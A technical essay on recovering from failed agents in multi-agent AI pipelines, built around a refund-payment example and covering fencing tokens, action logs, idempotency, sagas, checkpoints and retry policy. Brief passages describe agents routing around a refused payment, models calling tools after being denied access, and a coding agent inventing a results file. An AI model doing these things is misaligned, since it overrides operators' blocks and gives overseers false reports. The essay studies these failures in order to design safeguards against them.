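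In the documentation's example, someone kills an agent's terminal 55 seconds after the agent receives its task. At 175 seconds Marcus puts the task back on the list, and five seconds later a second agent picks it up. The second agent's instructions name the previous agent, give its last reported progress of 15%, and include the command for merging its branch. The second agent merges the saved changes and continues from there. This is much better than the repeated restarts that Li and colleagues saw. Uncommitted changes don't carry over, and neither does anything the first agent had worked out but not written down.

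Marcus has a weakness when the first agent is still running. If that agent reports progress after losing its lease, Marcus creates a new lease for it. According to the documentation, the worst result is that the task briefly appears unclaimed. But in the documentation's own example, another agent took the task within five seconds of its becoming available. The documentation describes no fencing token that would make the system reject the first agent's later work, so it seems both agents could continue with valid leases.

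This is probably tolerable for code. The two agents work on separate branches, so the duplication shows up when someone merges them, and it mostly just wastes effort. If the same scheme managed the refunds, a payment agent that resumed after stalling would regain its claim just by reporting progress, and would keep paying customers alongside its replacement.

### CoAgent lets the agents repair conflicts

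*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to let agents work on the same systems at the same time, with the same result as if they had worked one after another in some order. Database researchers call this property serializability. The two classical ways of achieving it in databases both work badly with agents.

The first is two-phase locking, in which an agent locks everything it reads or writes and keeps the locks until its task is finished. Agents hold these locks for minutes, whereas a database transaction might hold them for milliseconds. Agents also often search a whole codebase before changing one line, so they lock far more than they need. Two agents soon deadlock, each waiting for the other, and one has to start again.

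The other is the classical form of optimistic concurrency control, which is stricter than the one Cursor used. The system checks at the end of a task whether anything the agent read has changed, and if so, it discards and restarts the whole task, whereas an agent in Cursor's version lost only one write to a conflict. An irrelevant change to a log file can therefore waste many minutes of model time. The method also assumes that an agent's changes stay in a private area until the check, which is impossible when the agent is adjusting a live system.

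CoAgent relies on the model's ability to tell whether a change matters. It ranks the agents at the start, and every tool declares what it reads and writes. Agents then work without waiting, and their changes take effect immediately. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether its plan is still valid and redoes only the affected steps. Notifications always go from earlier-ranked agents to later ones, because otherwise two agents could keep overturning each other's work forever.

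When a change arrives in the wrong order and has to be reversed, CoAgent reverses it automatically. Every tool that makes a change comes with a step that saves what is needed to undo it and a script that undoes it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of its structure and contents. Outside emails and payments can't be undone, so CoAgent holds them until every earlier-ranked agent has finished.

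Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with two agents on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines running many services. A faulty update has left three services on a bad version. One agent finds and repairs them. The other sets up a trial copy of one of these services, using the version number it read before the repair. The first agent has already made its list of services to fix, so it misses the trial copy. Both agents report success, but the trial copy runs the bad version. The two agents never write to the same object, so giving each worker its own files, as Anthropic advises, would not have prevented this.

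Running the agents one after another took 50.2 seconds. Two-phase locking hit a deadlock but got the right result in 53.1 seconds, and abort-and-retry took 63.7 seconds. CoAgent took 32.8 seconds. It notified the second agent as soon as the first changed the version, and the second agent corrected its trial copy with a single command.

Lyu and colleagues tested ten such pairs of tasks, five from a simulated office and five from a live cluster, and ran each pair ten times with each method. The agents used DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model.

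| Method | Correct results | Speed, compared with one agent at a time | Tokens, compared with one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 13% of runs | About 1.5 times | About the same |
| Two-phase locking | Far more than with no coordination | 1.04 times | Substantially more |
| Abort and retry | Far more than with no coordination | 0.93 times | 1.83 times |
| CoAgent | Within 5% of one agent at a time | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |

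Locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per run and abort-and-retry produced 0.95 restarts, which used up nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. CoAgent's shortfall came from five of 100 runs in which an agent received a notification and wrongly decided it didn't matter. The researchers expect stronger models to make this mistake less often, which seems likely.

The pairs were also built to conflict, because the original benchmarks contained independent tasks. The 13% therefore applies to two agents that are bound to collide, and ordinary parallel work will do better. Each test had only two agents, so the results don't show how CoAgent would perform with twenty.

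In a separate test on 71 cluster-maintenance tasks, another agent built tools as they were needed. It built 25 tools, 12 of which made changes, and all 12 had a working undo script. This is encouraging because writing every undo script by hand would be a lot of work.

CoAgent's guarantee assumes that each agent finishes its task and responds correctly to notifications, and a dead agent does neither. If an earlier-ranked agent died without finishing, CoAgent's rule would hold back every later agent's payments until something removed the dead agent from the order. Lyu and colleagues don't describe how that would happen. The software could in principle use the saved undo scripts to reverse a dead agent's unfinished changes without its help, but the experiments didn't test this.

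### Which actions need a hard block

After a failure, enforcement in ordinary code has the decisive advantage of not needing the failed agent to cooperate. A gateway refuses the old payer's token whether that agent is dead, frozen or confused. But code can be much too strict, blocking an agent over a change that makes no difference, and it catches only the conflicts that someone thought to check for. A token on each service would not have stopped the trial copy from using the bad version, because both agents were authorized to make their changes.

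An agent that can judge a conflict wastes less work and can detect this kind of problem, but it will sometimes be wrong. An error in one run out of twenty is acceptable if the result is a trial copy that someone can fix before it goes live, but not if the agent is sending money.

The two approaches are compatible. CoAgent itself uses a hard block for payments, and it depends on software that every agent's actions must pass through. The sensible division is to withdraw a failed agent's claim in code every time, and to let live agents resolve conflicts between themselves when the actions are reversible.

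Refunds and deletions of data with no backup need the hard block. The bookkeeper's ledger entries can be corrected later, but the retailer should still add a token check to the ledger, because it controls the ledger and can do so easily. Draft code is a good candidate for repair by agents, especially when each agent has its own copy. So are system settings, as long as the software has saved the previous value.

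Kleppmann distinguishes locks that only save effort from locks that prevent real damage, and gives a duplicate notification as an example of a minor inconvenience. Although emails can't be recalled, a plain lease is enough for the notifier if the worst outcome is that a customer gets the same message twice. An email telling a customer they have received a refund should wait until the payment service has confirmed the payment.

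A hard block must also account for how an agent reacts to refusal. A conventional program usually stops when its token is rejected as outdated, but an agent with the goal of refunding 60 customers may treat the refusal as an obstacle and look for another way to pay them. The gateway's message should therefore state that the claim has been withdrawn and that the agent must stop, and the old payer should not be able to request a new token for itself.

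## Finding out what the failed agent had already done

Once the gateway refuses the old payer's requests, the coordinator can work out the status of each refund. In the example, 23 of the 60 refunds are finished and confirmed, one was sent but is unconfirmed, and 36 have not been started.

The coordinator doesn't have those numbers at first, though. If the payer reports only at the end of a batch, the coordinator has received no reports and all 60 refunds are uncertain. The aim is to reduce the number of uncertain refunds as far as possible, then handle the rest safely.

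Refund 24 is the hard case because the missing answer has several possible explanations. The network may have lost the request before it reached the payment service. The service may have paid the customer before the network lost its reply, or it may still be processing the refund. Resending the request could therefore pay the customer twice, and skipping it could leave the customer unpaid.

### Logging each action before it happens

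The easiest remedy has to be in place before anything fails. Before each refund goes out, the software writes a log entry with the order number and amount, and it adds the result when the payment service replies. Databases have long used this technique, called write-ahead logging, to recover from crashes.

The log works because the software writes each entry before it sends the refund. If it sent the refund first and crashed before writing the entry, the log would have no record of the refund and the replacement would pay again. If it writes the entry first and crashes before sending, the log shows a refund that never went out, and the replacement makes one unnecessary check.

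With this log, the 36 refunds that have no entry are safe to pay, and only refund 24 has an entry without a result. This is true only if every payment passes through the code that writes the log, and if the log survives the crash. The gateway is a good place for that code. The model shouldn't keep the log itself, because it could omit an entry, just as Cursor's agents failed to release their locks.

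### An identifier that the payment service recognises

If refund 24 has to go out again, the payment service needs a way to match it to the earlier request. When the coordinator creates the task, it should give each refund an identifier, such as "refund for order 8124", and every attempt should use the same one. An agent shouldn't make up identifiers, because its replacement may word them differently.

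An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but adding €150 to a customer's balance isn't. A payment service can make refunds idempotent by storing each identifier and returning the original result if it arrives again. The replacement can then resend refund 24, and the customer gets the money once, whether or not the earlier request went through. AWS's *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* recommends making every step of an agent's work idempotent.

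The retailer has to find out how long the service keeps identifiers, because they could expire if an agent fails on Friday and nobody handles it until Monday. The service should also reject a known identifier that arrives with a different amount. The replacement agent must not merge two refunds to the same customer into one payment, because the merged payment would match neither identifier.

### Reconciliation

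If the service doesn't recognise repeated requests, the coordinator has to look up what happened, which is called reconciliation. It should search by identifier or order number, because a search by customer and amount might turn up last month's refund instead.

The lookup can show that the refund happened, show that it didn't, or fail to settle the question. A missing refund doesn't prove that the request failed, because the request may still be in transit or the service's list may be out of date. The coordinator should wait until the old request can no longer succeed before concluding that no refund took place.

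| Entry in the action log | What the payment service shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | No refund | Pay the customer |
| Sent, no result | A refund | Record it as paid and don't resend it |
| Sent, no result | Definitely no refund | Resend it with the same identifier |
| Sent, no result | Unclear | Hold this refund and continue with the others |
| Confirmed | A refund | Nothing |
| Confirmed | No refund | Ask a person to investigate, because one record is wrong |

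### Crash tests of these safeguards

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these safeguards by deliberately causing failures (fault injection). In the tests, the runtime (the software that carries out an agent's tool calls) could add an alert, create or update a support ticket, or move a case between states. A separate record on the receiving side counted the actions that actually happened.

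Xu used ten kinds of fault. Three stopped the program at different points: after it had reserved the action in its log, just before the action, and just after it. The others were a lost or delayed reply, a failed attempt to mark the action complete, a failed write of the supporting evidence, a pause or forced stop, a duplicate request, invalid authorization, and tampering with the evidence. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux. Each set included 4,000 fault-free runs for comparison.

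The full runtime checked authorization, logged each action before taking it, used identifiers that the receiving system recognised, and reconciled after a crash. It also sealed its evidence against tampering. Three simpler versions had no lasting record of individual actions and no protection against repeating them.

In 200 trials with either a crash just after the action or a duplicate request, the full runtime never repeated an action. Each simpler version repeated one in 117 of the trials. When Xu switched off only reconciliation, the runtime still repeated no actions, but all 100 crashes just after an action left the outcome unknown. In the refund pipeline, a runtime without reconciliation would not pay customer 24 twice, but the bookkeeper still wouldn't know whether to record the first payment.

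That last result follows partly from how Xu built the runtime. When it gets a repeated request for an unfinished action, it reports the outcome as ambiguous and doesn't send the request again. If a payment service returns the original result for an identifier it has already seen, resending the request would reveal the outcome, so reconciliation matters most when the service can't return that result.

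Xu also removed the action log along with the functions that depend on it. There were still no repeats, but in all 170 relevant trials the action had happened without a finished entry in the log. Successful recoveries fell from 300 to 200 out of 300. Xu removed four functions at once, so the test can't show which one mattered.

Xu reran the lost-reply trials separately because the original ones had no proof that the faults had occurred. The simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full runtime never did. Every repeat involved an alert or a ticket. Case changes were never repeated, because the receiving system accepted a change only if the case was still in its old state. A payment service that refuses to refund an order twice would give the retailer similar protection without any identifiers. The 66% therefore reflects Xu's mix of actions and is not an estimate of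 how often agents repeat actions in real use.

The full runtime ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version. On Linux it handled 42 actions a second instead of 319, and on Windows 3 instead of 21. Even at the Windows speed, 60 refunds would take 20 seconds, much less than the time a model takes to choose its actions. The more serious problem appeared when Xu made the evidence fail to save. The full runtime does not mark an action complete without evidence, so it left 75 of 100 such trials unresolved. A retailer should accept that for refunds, but it would be excessive for routine notifications.

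Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 invented cases and replayed them in every version. This made the comparison fair, but no model had to decide anything after a fault. The study therefore tests the runtime but not a model's judgement, such as whether a replacement agent would leave an unresolved refund alone or find another way to pay it. The 7,513 trials are also far from independent, because the responses contained only 42 distinct actions. Everything ran on single machines against a test database, and Xu also built the simpler versions. The direction of the results is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

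### Undoing finished steps

Sometimes the job can't go forward, and leaving it half done is worse than not having started. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, looked at this problem in databases, where jobs lasting hours or days could lock records that other users needed. They proposed splitting such a job into short transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. Every transaction that might need reversing has a compensating transaction, C1 for T1 and so on. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

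T1, T2, ..., Tn

or

T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1

Either the whole job finishes, or the system reverses the finished steps, starting with the latest. They called such a job a saga.

Compensation reverses a step's effect without restoring the earlier state. If step T1 reserved an airline seat, its compensating step C1 cancels that reservation by subtracting one from the current number of bookings. It can't restore the old number, because other passengers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime. The code for the compensating steps also has to survive the crash. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing it in the database before the step it would reverse takes effect.

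They also describe save-points, which let a system undo a few steps and then continue. For instance, a job that crashes after T2 might run T1, T2, C2, T2, T3, going back only to the save-point after T1.

The refunds should go forward, because each is independent of the others and doubt about the 24th is no reason to take money back from 23 customers. A trip is different, since a hotel booking is no use without the flight. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses this example to apply sagas to agents. If the flight booking fails, its design cancels the hotel and train bookings that depend on it, using saved confirmation numbers and cancellation policies.

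Chang and Geng tested planning puzzles instead of real bookings, on early-2025 models that are now old, but one error is still instructive. In a puzzle about getting guests to a wedding, a traffic alert at 1:00 p.m. forced the models to replan. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leaving for the airport at 1:00, although he had already got there at 12:40. A replacement payer could also plan steps that had already been completed if it starts a fresh plan from the list of 60 orders. SagaLLM guards against this by keeping completed actions in a log that later plans can't change. The comparison with ordinary models is weak, because Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly but also call the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible.

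While refund 24 is unconfirmed, compensation is as risky as resending. If the customer received the money twice, the retailer can try to recover up to €200, but if the refund never went out, the same step takes money from someone who received nothing. Reconciliation has to come first, and even then, a customer who was paid twice has seen the extra payment and may have spent it.

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting data with no backup. A pipeline should leave these as late as possible, after every check that could stop the job. If the coordinator can't tell whether one has already happened, it has to risk the less harmful mistake. It can resend a harmless email, but it should hold customer 24's refund, pay the other 36 customers, and ask a person to check with the payment service whether the refund went through. The held refund needs a deadline and a named owner,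 or customer 24 may never get the money.

### Checkpoints and replay

The action log protects the customers' money, but a replacement also needs the failed agent's working state, such as its instructions, conversation and notes. The software can load that state from a checkpoint, which is a copy saved at one moment, or rebuild it by replaying a log of everything that happened. A replay must reuse the recorded tool results and model choices, because repeating the tool calls would resend 23 refunds and rerunning the model might produce different choices.

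Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent starts several workers to search for information. Restarting after an error was expensive and frustrated users, so Anthropic used regular checkpoints and automatic retries to let the system resume from where the error occurred. The lead saves its plan outside its context, which the system cuts off beyond 200,000 tokens. Anthropic also recommends that workers save results in files and pass the lead a reference. These files would still be available if the worker that wrote them failed.

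When a tool fails, the software notifies the agent and lets it adapt. Anthropic says this works "surprisingly well" but gives no figures for how often agents recovered. Searches are also much safer to repeat than payments.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a later service that keeps the log separate from the agent. In an earlier design, the log, the agent's workspace and the program running the agent shared one container (an isolated computing environment), so the session was lost if the container failed. Now, if the program fails, a new copy can fetch the log and continue from the last event. If the workspace fails, the model receives an ordinary tool error and can request a new workspace. An agent that shortens its context to save space may also drop details it later needs, and it can reread them in the log.

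Both methods miss things. Restate's *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* points out that popular agent frameworks save only between steps, so they lose any work done since the last save. Restate sells an alternative, but the limitation is real. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, restores the state the agent registered and the folders the user listed. If there is no checkpoint, it restarts from the beginning.

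No method can restore reasoning that the agent never wrote down. The payer may have noticed that two orders share a bank account and planned to check them before paying. If that plan isn't in its messages or notes, the replacement has to notice the problem itself. This is one reason for agents to write down important findings as they go.

A checkpoint also doesn't record what has happened outside the pipeline, so one saved after refund 23 has refund 24 as the next step, whether or not the customer has already been paid. The software should restore the checkpoint, compare it with the action log, and reconcile any differences before the agent makes another call. If the payer misread an amount or got stuck in a loop, restoring its latest checkpoint may bring the problem back, so the coordinator should use an earlier one or start a new agent with a written handover.

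### Keeping the work that is still good

If an agent finishes but its output is wrong, the coordinator has to work out what else the error affected. Starting over discards good results, and retrying the last step may repeat the error. *Dittany* repairs only the affected part of the job. It uses the user's request and the application's source code to build a graph of the results the job needs, the conditions each result must meet, and the later tasks that use it.

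Dittany checks results as they arrive, using ordinary code for things like totals and a model for questions of meaning, and keeps those that pass. If a result fails but the agent had suitable inputs, Dittany corrects or repeats that one action. If an input is missing or unsuitable, it adds tasks to produce one and revises the unfinished tasks that depend on it. If an accepted result turns out to be wrong, Dittany also rechecks finished work that relied on it.

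Its main example is a family trip with a $3,000 budget. Lodging at $2,880 and transport at $720 were each acceptable, but together cost $3,600. None of the other lodging already found was suitable, so choosing again from the same list couldn't help. Dittany kept the route and transport, searched for more lodging, and found some for $1,980, which brought the total to $2,700.

The researchers tested it on 9,000 tasks across 30 open-source applications, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table compares it with the unmodified applications, with returning to a checkpoint, and with Reflexion, in which an agent writes a critique of its failed attempt before trying again.

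| Method | Tasks completed correctly | Tokens, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| No added recovery | 58.0% | 318 |
| Reflexion | 63.5% | 495 |
| Return to a checkpoint and redo the rest | 58.2% | 431 |
| Dittany, correcting single actions only | 52.5% | 326 |
| Dittany, revising the remaining tasks only | 69.2% | 451 |
| Dittany, both kinds of repair | 84.8% | 375 |

Returning to a checkpoint used 36% more tokens than no recovery and gained almost nothing. Correcting single actions alone did worse than leaving the applications as they were, so we can't assume that local retries help.

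Results varied widely between applications. A stock-analysis application rose from 2.7% to 98.7%, largely because its reports had been missing one required measure of volatility. Four applications got worse, and Dittany failed 431 tasks that the unmodified applications had completed. It also missed about a fifth of the runs that contained a failure. Some of the token figures are estimates.

Dittany caught failures including invalid tool calls, malformed outputs and wrong calculations, but the researchers didn't kill agents partway through a payment. They warn that effects outside the system can prevent the checks needed to reuse a result. Suppose the retailer's checker approved the wrong amount for three orders. The other 57 approvals are still good. If the payer hasn't reached the three bad ones, the retailer only needs to correct the amounts. If it has already paid them, repeating the payments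 would make things worse, so the retailer needs to send a top-up or request repayment, each with its own identifier, and correct the ledger and emails.

### The handover note

The coordinator's software should write the handover note from the action log, the task list and the results of reconciliation, because an agent that has stopped running can't write one and a malfunctioning one may write a misleading note.

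Vague instructions cause trouble even when nothing has failed. Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. A replacement agent also needs to know what has already happened. Chang and Geng's list of what to record is useful for this because it includes the reasons for decisions, the alternatives considered, the dependencies between steps, and how to reverse them.

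For the new payer, the note should contain:

- the original task in its original words, including the 60 orders, the €200 limit and the rule of one payment per order
- the identifier, amount and status of every refund, with the 23 confirmed ones marked "do not resend"
- the time refund 24 went out, what the payment service showed when the coordinator checked, and whether to resend it or leave it alone
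- the evidence for each status, distinguishing the payment service's confirmations from the old payer's own statements
- how the old payer failed and what it had already tried, so that the replacement doesn't repeat a call that hangs
- any findings and decisions that affect the remaining refunds, with the reasons for them
- how far the bookkeeper and notifier have got, so that they don't process the first 23 refunds again
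- which steps the replacement can reverse, how to do it, and which steps are final
- the locations of the full log, the working files and the latest usable checkpoint
- the replacement's current fencing token, and confirmation that the old one no longer works

Anything the coordinator couldn't establish should appear in the note as unknown. If the note lists refunds 24 to 60 as remaining when refund 24 may already have gone through, the replacement can pay customer 24 twice while following its instructions exactly.

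## Choosing whether to retry, reassign, replan or stop

The coordinator now has a handover note and a list of 36 refunds that are safe to pay. It still has to decide which agent should pay them, and whether to go ahead without knowing why the payer stopped responding.

### Seven possible responses

Retrying with the same agent is the quickest response because its context is intact and it needs no handover. This works best when the cause was outside the agent and has probably passed, like the rate limit that interrupted the Claude Code worker in Li and colleagues' study. It works badly when the agent misread something or got stuck in a loop, because the text that misled it is still in its context.

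A fresh copy of the failed agent has the same role, tools and access, but an empty context. Starting one discards any misreading by the first agent, along with anything useful it never wrote down. This doesn't help if a tool is broken or the instructions are wrong, since the copy gets the same ones.

Reassigning the task to a different kind of agent makes sense if the first one wasn't capable enough, for example because it ran on a small model. The coordinator can also do the task itself. It already has the whole job in its context, but doing the task fills that context with detail and keeps it from supervising the other workers properly. Either replacement may need access it didn't have before, which is a reason to prefer a fresh copy of the failed agent.

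Replanning changes the list of tasks. If the retailer's ledger is offline, the bookkeeper could write its entries to a file and import them tomorrow. Replanning suits a fault that will last, though a coordinator that replans the whole job may throw away good work.

The coordinator can also deliver a partial result and list what's missing. Twenty-three refunds are useful without the other 37, but half a program may not even build. If no agent has the authority or information to settle the problem, the coordinator can stop and ask a person, though the answer may not come until morning.

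### What the choice depends on

The coordinator should first work out whether the fault will clear up without help, as a dropped connection usually does, or persist, as with a cancelled password. A lack of response could mean either, so the coordinator can run a simple test, such as asking the payment service to look up an old refund. If it gets an answer, the service is working and the fault is probably in the payer.

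The choice also depends on whether the failed agent's work is essential. If the notifier fails, customers still get their money and the emails can wait, but if the payer fails, the job has no point.

The choice also depends on whether the failed step's effects can be undone. Retrying a draft only takes more time, but the coordinator has to find out whether a payment went through before trying it again.

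Finally, the choice depends on how much time remains after setting aside enough to combine and deliver the results. The coordinators in Li and colleagues' paper sometimes used all the remaining time on waiting or on more workers, and had none left to finish.

### When a retry saves time

Suppose a retry takes 2 minutes and reassignment takes 10. If the coordinator reassigns at once, the task takes 10 minutes. If it retries first, the task takes 2 minutes when the retry works and 12 when it doesn't. With *p* as the chance that the retry works, the expected time is

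2 + (1 − *p*) × 10 = 12 − 10*p* minutes.

This is less than 10 only if *p* is above 0.2, so a retry saves time on average only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. In general, the threshold is the retry time divided by the reassignment time.

A failed retry often takes longer than a successful one because the coordinator has to wait for a timeout. Suppose a retry takes 2 minutes if it succeeds and 8 if it fails, and a failed retry is followed by a fallback that takes 10 minutes. If the retry succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time is 18 − 16*p* minutes, so retrying first is faster on average than going straight to the fallback only if *p* is greater than one half.

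A second retry is harder to justify than the first, because the first retry's failure is evidence that the fault is lasting. Suppose half of all faults are temporary, and a retry fixes 80% of those but none of the lasting ones. Out of 100 faults, the first retry fixes 40, well above the threshold. Only 10 of the remaining 60 are temporary, so a second retry would fix 8, or 13% of the 60. That is below the threshold, so the coordinator should reassign the task.

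Comparing averages also ignores the deadline. With 11 minutes left, immediately reassigning a 10-minute job gets it done on time, but a failed 2-minute retry would leave only 9 minutes for it. The coordinator should therefore skip the retry unless it is nearly certain to work.

All of this assumes that reassignment always succeeds and that a failed attempt only wastes time. The time saved by a retry doesn't matter if the retry could pay a customer twice.

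### How three attempts become 27

When several layers of software each retry failed requests, the attempts multiply, so limits that look modest separately can produce a total that no engineer chose. Suppose the code library that contacts the payment service tries each request up to three times, the gateway calls the library up to three times, and the payer calls the gateway up to three times. One lookup can then become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. If the coordinator also tries three payers in turn, the total can reach 81.

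Retries can make failures worse in ordinary software too. A developer's account on DZone describes an inventory service whose slowest responses went from about 0.2 to 1.2 seconds. The order system above it timed out and retried three times, and the layer above that retried as well. Each user click produced between nine and 27 calls, which turned a slow service into a partial outage. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* warns that retries can amplify a low error rate into a cascading failure, where one overloaded part brings down others.

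The blog tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent that hits its rate limit, retries, hits the limit again, and uses up its whole token allowance without finishing any work. The blog recommends a cap of two or three retries across the whole software stack, so if the lowest layer retries three times, the gateway and the agent don't retry at all.

AWS's *Control and limit retry calls* (2022) gives nearly the opposite advice about where retries belong. It suggests allowing zero or one in the lower layers and leaving the rest to the layers above. Either arrangement prevents retries from multiplying across layers. For the refunds, the gateway is the best place to retry because it sends the same request each time, whereas a model may reword it. The gateway can also count the attempts for each order regardless of which agent makes them, so a replacement agent doesn't restart the count.

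The gateway should wait longer after each failure and vary the wait at random, so that several agents don't all retry at the same moment. Google requires this of every program that calls another over its network. A shared allowance of retries also helps. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a scheme in which each retry uses up part of the allowance and successful requests refill it, so retries soon run out during a long outage.

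### Faults that a retry can't fix

A retry cap limits the damage but doesn't make the retries useful. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (August 2026) tested which faults a model recovers from when they stay in place. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of sums in which each step used the previous answer, and wrote one of five faults into its instructions: a broken tool (the most obvious), ambiguous delegation (the required operation was unclear), context pollution (misleading material in the context), conflicting outputs from different agents, or premature action.

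The experiment had 150 runs, 30 for each fault, spread over three policies. One policy always took the same route, one chose a route from keywords, and one added automatic retries. The researchers then repeated the experiment, presenting the same calculations as a loan approval with steps for an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager.

| Fault | Correct final answer, plain sums | Correct final answer, loan approval |
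|---|---|---|
| Broken tool | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous delegation | 30% | 40% |
| Context pollution | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting outputs | 0% | 0% |
| Premature action | 0% | 0% |

The model worked around the broken tool by doing the sum itself. In the loan version it did this less often, but it was slightly better at guessing what an unclear instruction meant, perhaps because the job titles offered a clue. With 30 runs per fault, a shift from 30% to 40% could easily be due to chance.

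Retrying never rescued a run with any of the last three faults. It repeated the error and delayed its discovery. The pattern was much the same with stronger and weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 also recovered from every broken tool. Across all three models, the only recoveries from the last three faults were Opus's, in 10% of the runs with conflicting outputs.

When Chen and colleagues gave the model the correct value from the previous step and permission to correct mistakes, it recovered in 67% of runs with the less obvious faults. With permission alone, it recovered in 8%. Finding a trustworthy input therefore helps the coordinator more than telling an agent to check its work.

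A retry should start from the first bad step, because rerunning the last step can't help when its input is already wrong. On average, a single error at the start of a three-step chain spoiled 0.9 later steps, and one at the start of a seven-step chain spoiled 4.7.

These results come from one model working through a staged chain, with no separate agents. The zeros and the spread of errors are partly due to the task's design, because each step uses the previous value and a wrong one spoils the final answer. The 100% for broken tools also depends on the task. A model can add numbers without a calculator, but an agent whose payment tool has failed has no harmless way to make the payment without it.

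### Matching the response to the fault

If different faults need different responses, a coordinator that diagnoses the fault first should do better than one that always retries. Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested this in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (June 2026). Their orchestrator looks for signs of failure, infers the type of fault, picks a response, and checks the result. It retries after a timeout, repairs malformed arguments, fetches new data when the old data is stale, and consults an independent source when two sources disagree. Every attempt, including a failed one, counts against a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the orchestrator returns a partial result if it's safe to do so, and otherwise stops or asks for help.

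The main test was a simulation with 100 invented tasks and predictable tools. It compared five methods at six levels of fault, three times each, for 9,000 runs. The self-healing orchestrator completed 98.8% of tasks, retrying alone 94.5%, and replanning from scratch 93.8%. A fixed workflow with no recovery completed 70.1%. The differences are larger among the runs where a fault actually occurred:

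| Fault | Always retry | Always replan from scratch | Response matched to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory evidence | 85.7% | 68.6% | 100.0% |
| Stale data | 73.1% | 64.6% | 100.0% |
| Malformed output | 68.8% | 71.1% | 98.2% |
| Partial response | 59.0% | 61.1% | 89.7% |
| Changed data format | 62.7% | 62.8% | 89.6% |
| Timeout | 62.9% | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Unavailable tool | 64.4% | 44.0% | 75.3% |

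Even the matched response failed about a quarter of the time when a tool was unavailable, the fault most like a payment service outage.

Diagnosis mattered most when few recovery attempts were allowed. With one attempt, matching the response to the diagnosis completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 88.2% for replanning and 85.3% for retrying. With five attempts, all three were above 99%. The matched response used 3.25 calls per task, compared with 3.63 for replanning and 2.24 for retrying. In a separate test, removing the diagnosis step reduced success from 99.3% to 95.7%.

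Retrying fixed stale data in 73% of cases, even though reading the same old data again shouldn't make it newer. This is probably because the simulation draws the faults afresh for each recovery attempt, so a retry can succeed by luck. Chen and colleagues left the fault in place, and retrying did not help with the hidden ones. Whether the faults were temporary or lasting was largely built into each experiment, so neither success rate can be used to predict how often a retry will work in a real pipeline, though both experiments show that it depends on the fault.

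Suresh Babu and Agrawal also tested tools that returned plausible wrong answers. Methods that didn't check results let a wrong answer through in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs, and the self-healing orchestrator had the highest rate when its checker was switched off. With the checker on, it let none through. But the checker judged answers by each task's own success criteria, which a real coordinator rarely has.

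They also ran a small test with a live model choosing the tools. All three recovery methods completed all 30 of their runs, so the test can't show which is best. They wrote both the tasks and the recovery rules, which may have favoured their own design. Their suggested order of responses is still sensible. It starts with a narrow, low-effort repair while the rest of the work can be trusted, and moves to replanning or asking a person only when such a repair can't work.

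### How the error reaches the agent

A correct diagnosis is wasted if the agent doesn't act on it. In November 2026, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, examined how the placement of an error message changes what a model does next. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current ones, and sorted errors by the right reaction:

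- after a temporary error, such as a service that is briefly unavailable, repeat the call
- after a fixable error, such as an empty field that needs a value, correct the call
- after an unrecoverable error, such as a refusal of access, stop and tell the user

Errors normally arrive in the tool's reply. When they did, five of the first six models tested retried the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and its reply from the conversation and instead described the error in a note in the user's message, the same five models nearly always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors.

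But removing the failed call also led the Llama models to keep calling tools after they were refused access. Llama 3.1 8B didn't stop once in 60 cases, even when the note said "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 when a new message was placed after the failed call. Llama 3.3 70B stopped 95% of the time with the original error message, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the failed call kept and a new message added.

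The researchers then built the new message into the software that runs the models. The software automatically recognised some errors and added a one-sentence instruction on what to do. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. On another benchmark, Loud/Quiet, it made no measurable difference.

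They also ran a coding agent on six tasks with each of two models, using a data service that refused access. With the added message, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs after a single request. Without it, the agent did so in only seven. In five runs it wrote a results file, whose contents it must have made up because it had no data. The test is small, but it shows that an agent left to interpret a permanent failure may invent results instead of reporting the problem.

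Knowing the type of error raised scores more than the wording did. The automatic rules gave the correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors. A program that knew the exact type of each fault scored another 16.8 points higher with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones, even though it left its guidance in the tool's reply. The gateway in the refund pipeline can often identify the error type because it receives the payment service's error codes. It should label each error with its type and keep the failed call visible, and the surrounding software should put the instruction in a new message.

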